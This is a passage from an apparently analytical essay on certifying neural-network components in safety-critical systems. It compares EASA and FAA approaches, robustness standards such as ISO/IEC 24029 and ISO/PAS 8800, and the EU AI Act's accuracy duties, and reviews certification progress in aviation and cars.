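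*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft's opening chapters, explains that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned component, so the aim is to bound the uncertainty, with the ODD as a "proxy" for tracing outputs to requirements. The essay also describes a credit for systems that demonstrably make operations safer overall. EASA could lower such a system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. To earn the credit, a firm would need to compare harm with and without the system. SMIRK's published results lack such a comparison even for its monitor.

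### European and American approaches

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach as top-down. EASA writes general objectives and then approves applications against them. The US regulator, the FAA, works from the bottom up. It agrees on evidence for one product at a time, through documents called issue papers, and expects general standards to follow from that experience.

EASA and the FAA both start with low-criticality functions. Aviation assigns development assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). At first, EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B, and will accept others only if they were trained offline with supervised learning. The FAA favours starting at level D. Losing Daedalean's traffic detection without warning can be hazardous even with a pilot flying, so the function would normally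 require level B. It would therefore probably fall outside the first approvals unless other equipment reduced the consequences of losing it.

The joint standard is meant to bring the two sides together, as the shared standard for airborne software did. Its first version covers only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on initial guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026, but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

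This delay matters to EASA, which worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking. The FAA has a more basic concern, that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. It has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
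- the model's behaviour inside and outside the ODD
- the expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in the output
- the sensitivity of the output to disturbed inputs
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

Robustness tests and proofs supply evidence on sensitivity, and OOD detection matters for behaviour outside the ODD. But under the FAA's definition, any output inside the ODD is intended behaviour and any output outside it is unintended. The bearing network's false increase in predicted life would therefore count as intended, because it occurs inside the ODD. Engineers would catch it only if they also wrote a requirement on the direction of the change.

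The two approaches produce different paperwork for the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without agreement, firms may have to certify a product twice, and the cost could keep learned components out of aircraft. They recommend joint pilot projects and mutual recognition under the existing US–EU safety agreement.

### Standards outside aviation

ISO/IEC 24029 addresses the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 covers formal methods, which require engineers to first specify the expected response in detail. Part 3, a draft (ISO, 2025), covers statistical methods, which can explore more of the input space but are not sound. Its vocabulary differs slightly from common usage. "Stability" means that the output does not change at all, while "sensitivity" means that it stays within a limit, as in the bearing network's noise requirement.

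The draft asks for work throughout a network's life:

1. Before development, specify the perturbations and justify the thresholds.
2. Before release, test each perturbation separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations.
3. When moving to other hardware, check the effect of changed arithmetic.
4. In service, regularly collect representative data and repeat the checks against the same thresholds.

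Testing perturbations separately avoids the problem with the surface-defect study, which mixed blur, brightness and noise. Under the draft, a system can also be robust because it hands over to a person, in which case the assessment can focus on how well the OOD detector triggers the handover.

A network passes one of the robustness tests if its performance drops by less than the threshold when conditions get worse. A network that predicts 700 hours for every bearing would pass, because noise doesn't change its predictions. Engineers therefore need to set a minimum performance as well as a maximum drop.

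For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 extends two standards, one on faults in electronic systems and one on hazards that arise when a function performs inadequately without a fault. Carmakers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component from the risks of the whole vehicle, check that the data support those requirements, and present the evidence in an assurance case. It also covers monitoring after release. It would typically apply to a system like SMIRK, but the maker would still choose the limits.

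ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety in general, including in factories. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to achieve the required properties, and engineers can identify them. For Class III, no sufficient set of methods is known. A small network with provable properties could plausibly belong to Class II, while a camera network with no precise specification may fall into Class III. The report is only informative, but ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this approach into requirements.

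### The AI Act's duty on accuracy and robustness

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article gives backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and includes adversarial examples among the attacks to guard against. It sets no numerical level and does not require proofs or OOD detectors.

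The EU has postponed these duties through an amendment in force since 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas or water, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft, cars and trains. Instead, the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. Article 108 sets this requirement for aviation. An aircraft maker will therefore meet the Act's requirements through EASA's rules, and the dates in those rules will matter more to it than the dates in the Act.

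### Certification without numerical thresholds

Neither Article 15 nor any of EASA's five objectives sets a maximum failure rate for a network. LM-13, for example, calls for the applicant to perform and document a verification but sets no pass mark.

Aviation has long certified conventional software without setting a failure rate. Its main software standard, DO-178C, lists objectives, and more of them apply as the assurance level rises. A universal error limit would also make little sense for learned components, because missing 5% of good cruising altitudes wastes some fuel, while missing 5% of pedestrians could kill people. EASA (2026) therefore calls proportionality a cornerstone and wants the effort to match both the risk and the reliance placed on the system. Its objectives still lead to numbers indirectly, because applicants have to choose performance metrics and use the measured results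 in the safety assessment.

The comparison with conventional software is imperfect, though, because engineers can use tracing and coverage to judge when they have tested such software enough, and the new objectives supply no equivalent for a network's weights. The applicant also chooses which perturbations to test. The runway detector performed far better with fog than with noise, so a firm that tested only fog would report a far more robust network. To address this, Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate.

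The ISO draft takes a middle position, requiring engineers to fix and justify a threshold before the assessment but supplying no values. Fixing the threshold first would prevent what happened in SMIRK's evaluation, where the team judged one result against a looser limit than the written requirement. But the draft also allows a firm that sets no threshold at the start to set one after measuring a baseline, so the firm can choose a limit it already knows the network will meet.

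Objectives without fixed numbers can support certification if the applicant commits to limits before testing and derives them from the harm a failure would cause. Even then, the evidence has to be able to reach those limits. European guidance for large aeroplanes gives average failure rates for each level of severity. The table applies the 3/n rule to them:

| Effect of failure | Usual assurance level | Guideline rate per flight hour | Failure-free test hours needed |
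|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | B | below 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | A | below 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A large simulation campaign could supply 300,000 hours, if the regulator trusts the simulator and the hours are independent. Thirty million hours is about 3,400 years. The guideline rates apply to equipment failures, not design errors, so no rule requires a firm to demonstrate them by testing a network. But given these rates, stopping at level C is reasonable when most of the evidence comes from tests. A stronger case for level A or B would need proofs over the whole ODD, or a trusted reference or fallback.

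### What has been certified so far

No regulator appears to have announced that it has certified a learned component for a highly critical aircraft function. The best-documented step toward certification involves a Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruising altitudes. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. The agreement settles which evidence the FAA will accept for the network, but it does not certify a product.

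The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. Collins's initial submission described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. In describing the submission, Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof or OOD monitor. The case supports the argument in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) that such functions can enter service under existing rules.

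It is unclear how far that argument extends. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an industry speaker who described the Collins project says engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of the technology inside it. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that traditional design assurance cannot be relied on for such systems. The two views lead to much the same tests for altitude advice, because a bad suggestion does little harm, but they would lead to different tests for a network that steers the aircraft.

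Other approvals have taken longer than expected. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected PilotEye, a camera system developed with the avionics maker Avidyne, to be certified by early 2025 at the latest. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. No approval seems to have been publicly confirmed in either case.

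Cars with emergency braking systems that use neural networks are already on the road. Under UN Regulation No. 152, which applies in Europe, authorities approve the braking function of the whole vehicle. They review the maker's safety documents and run track tests with numerical limits on the speed at impact, but the regulation sets no separate test for the network. Impact speed is directly related to harm, but the tests cover very few situations. If the test dummies were dressed like the people in its training data, a car with SMIRK's monitor could pass every track test and still fail to brake for a construction worker dressed differently.
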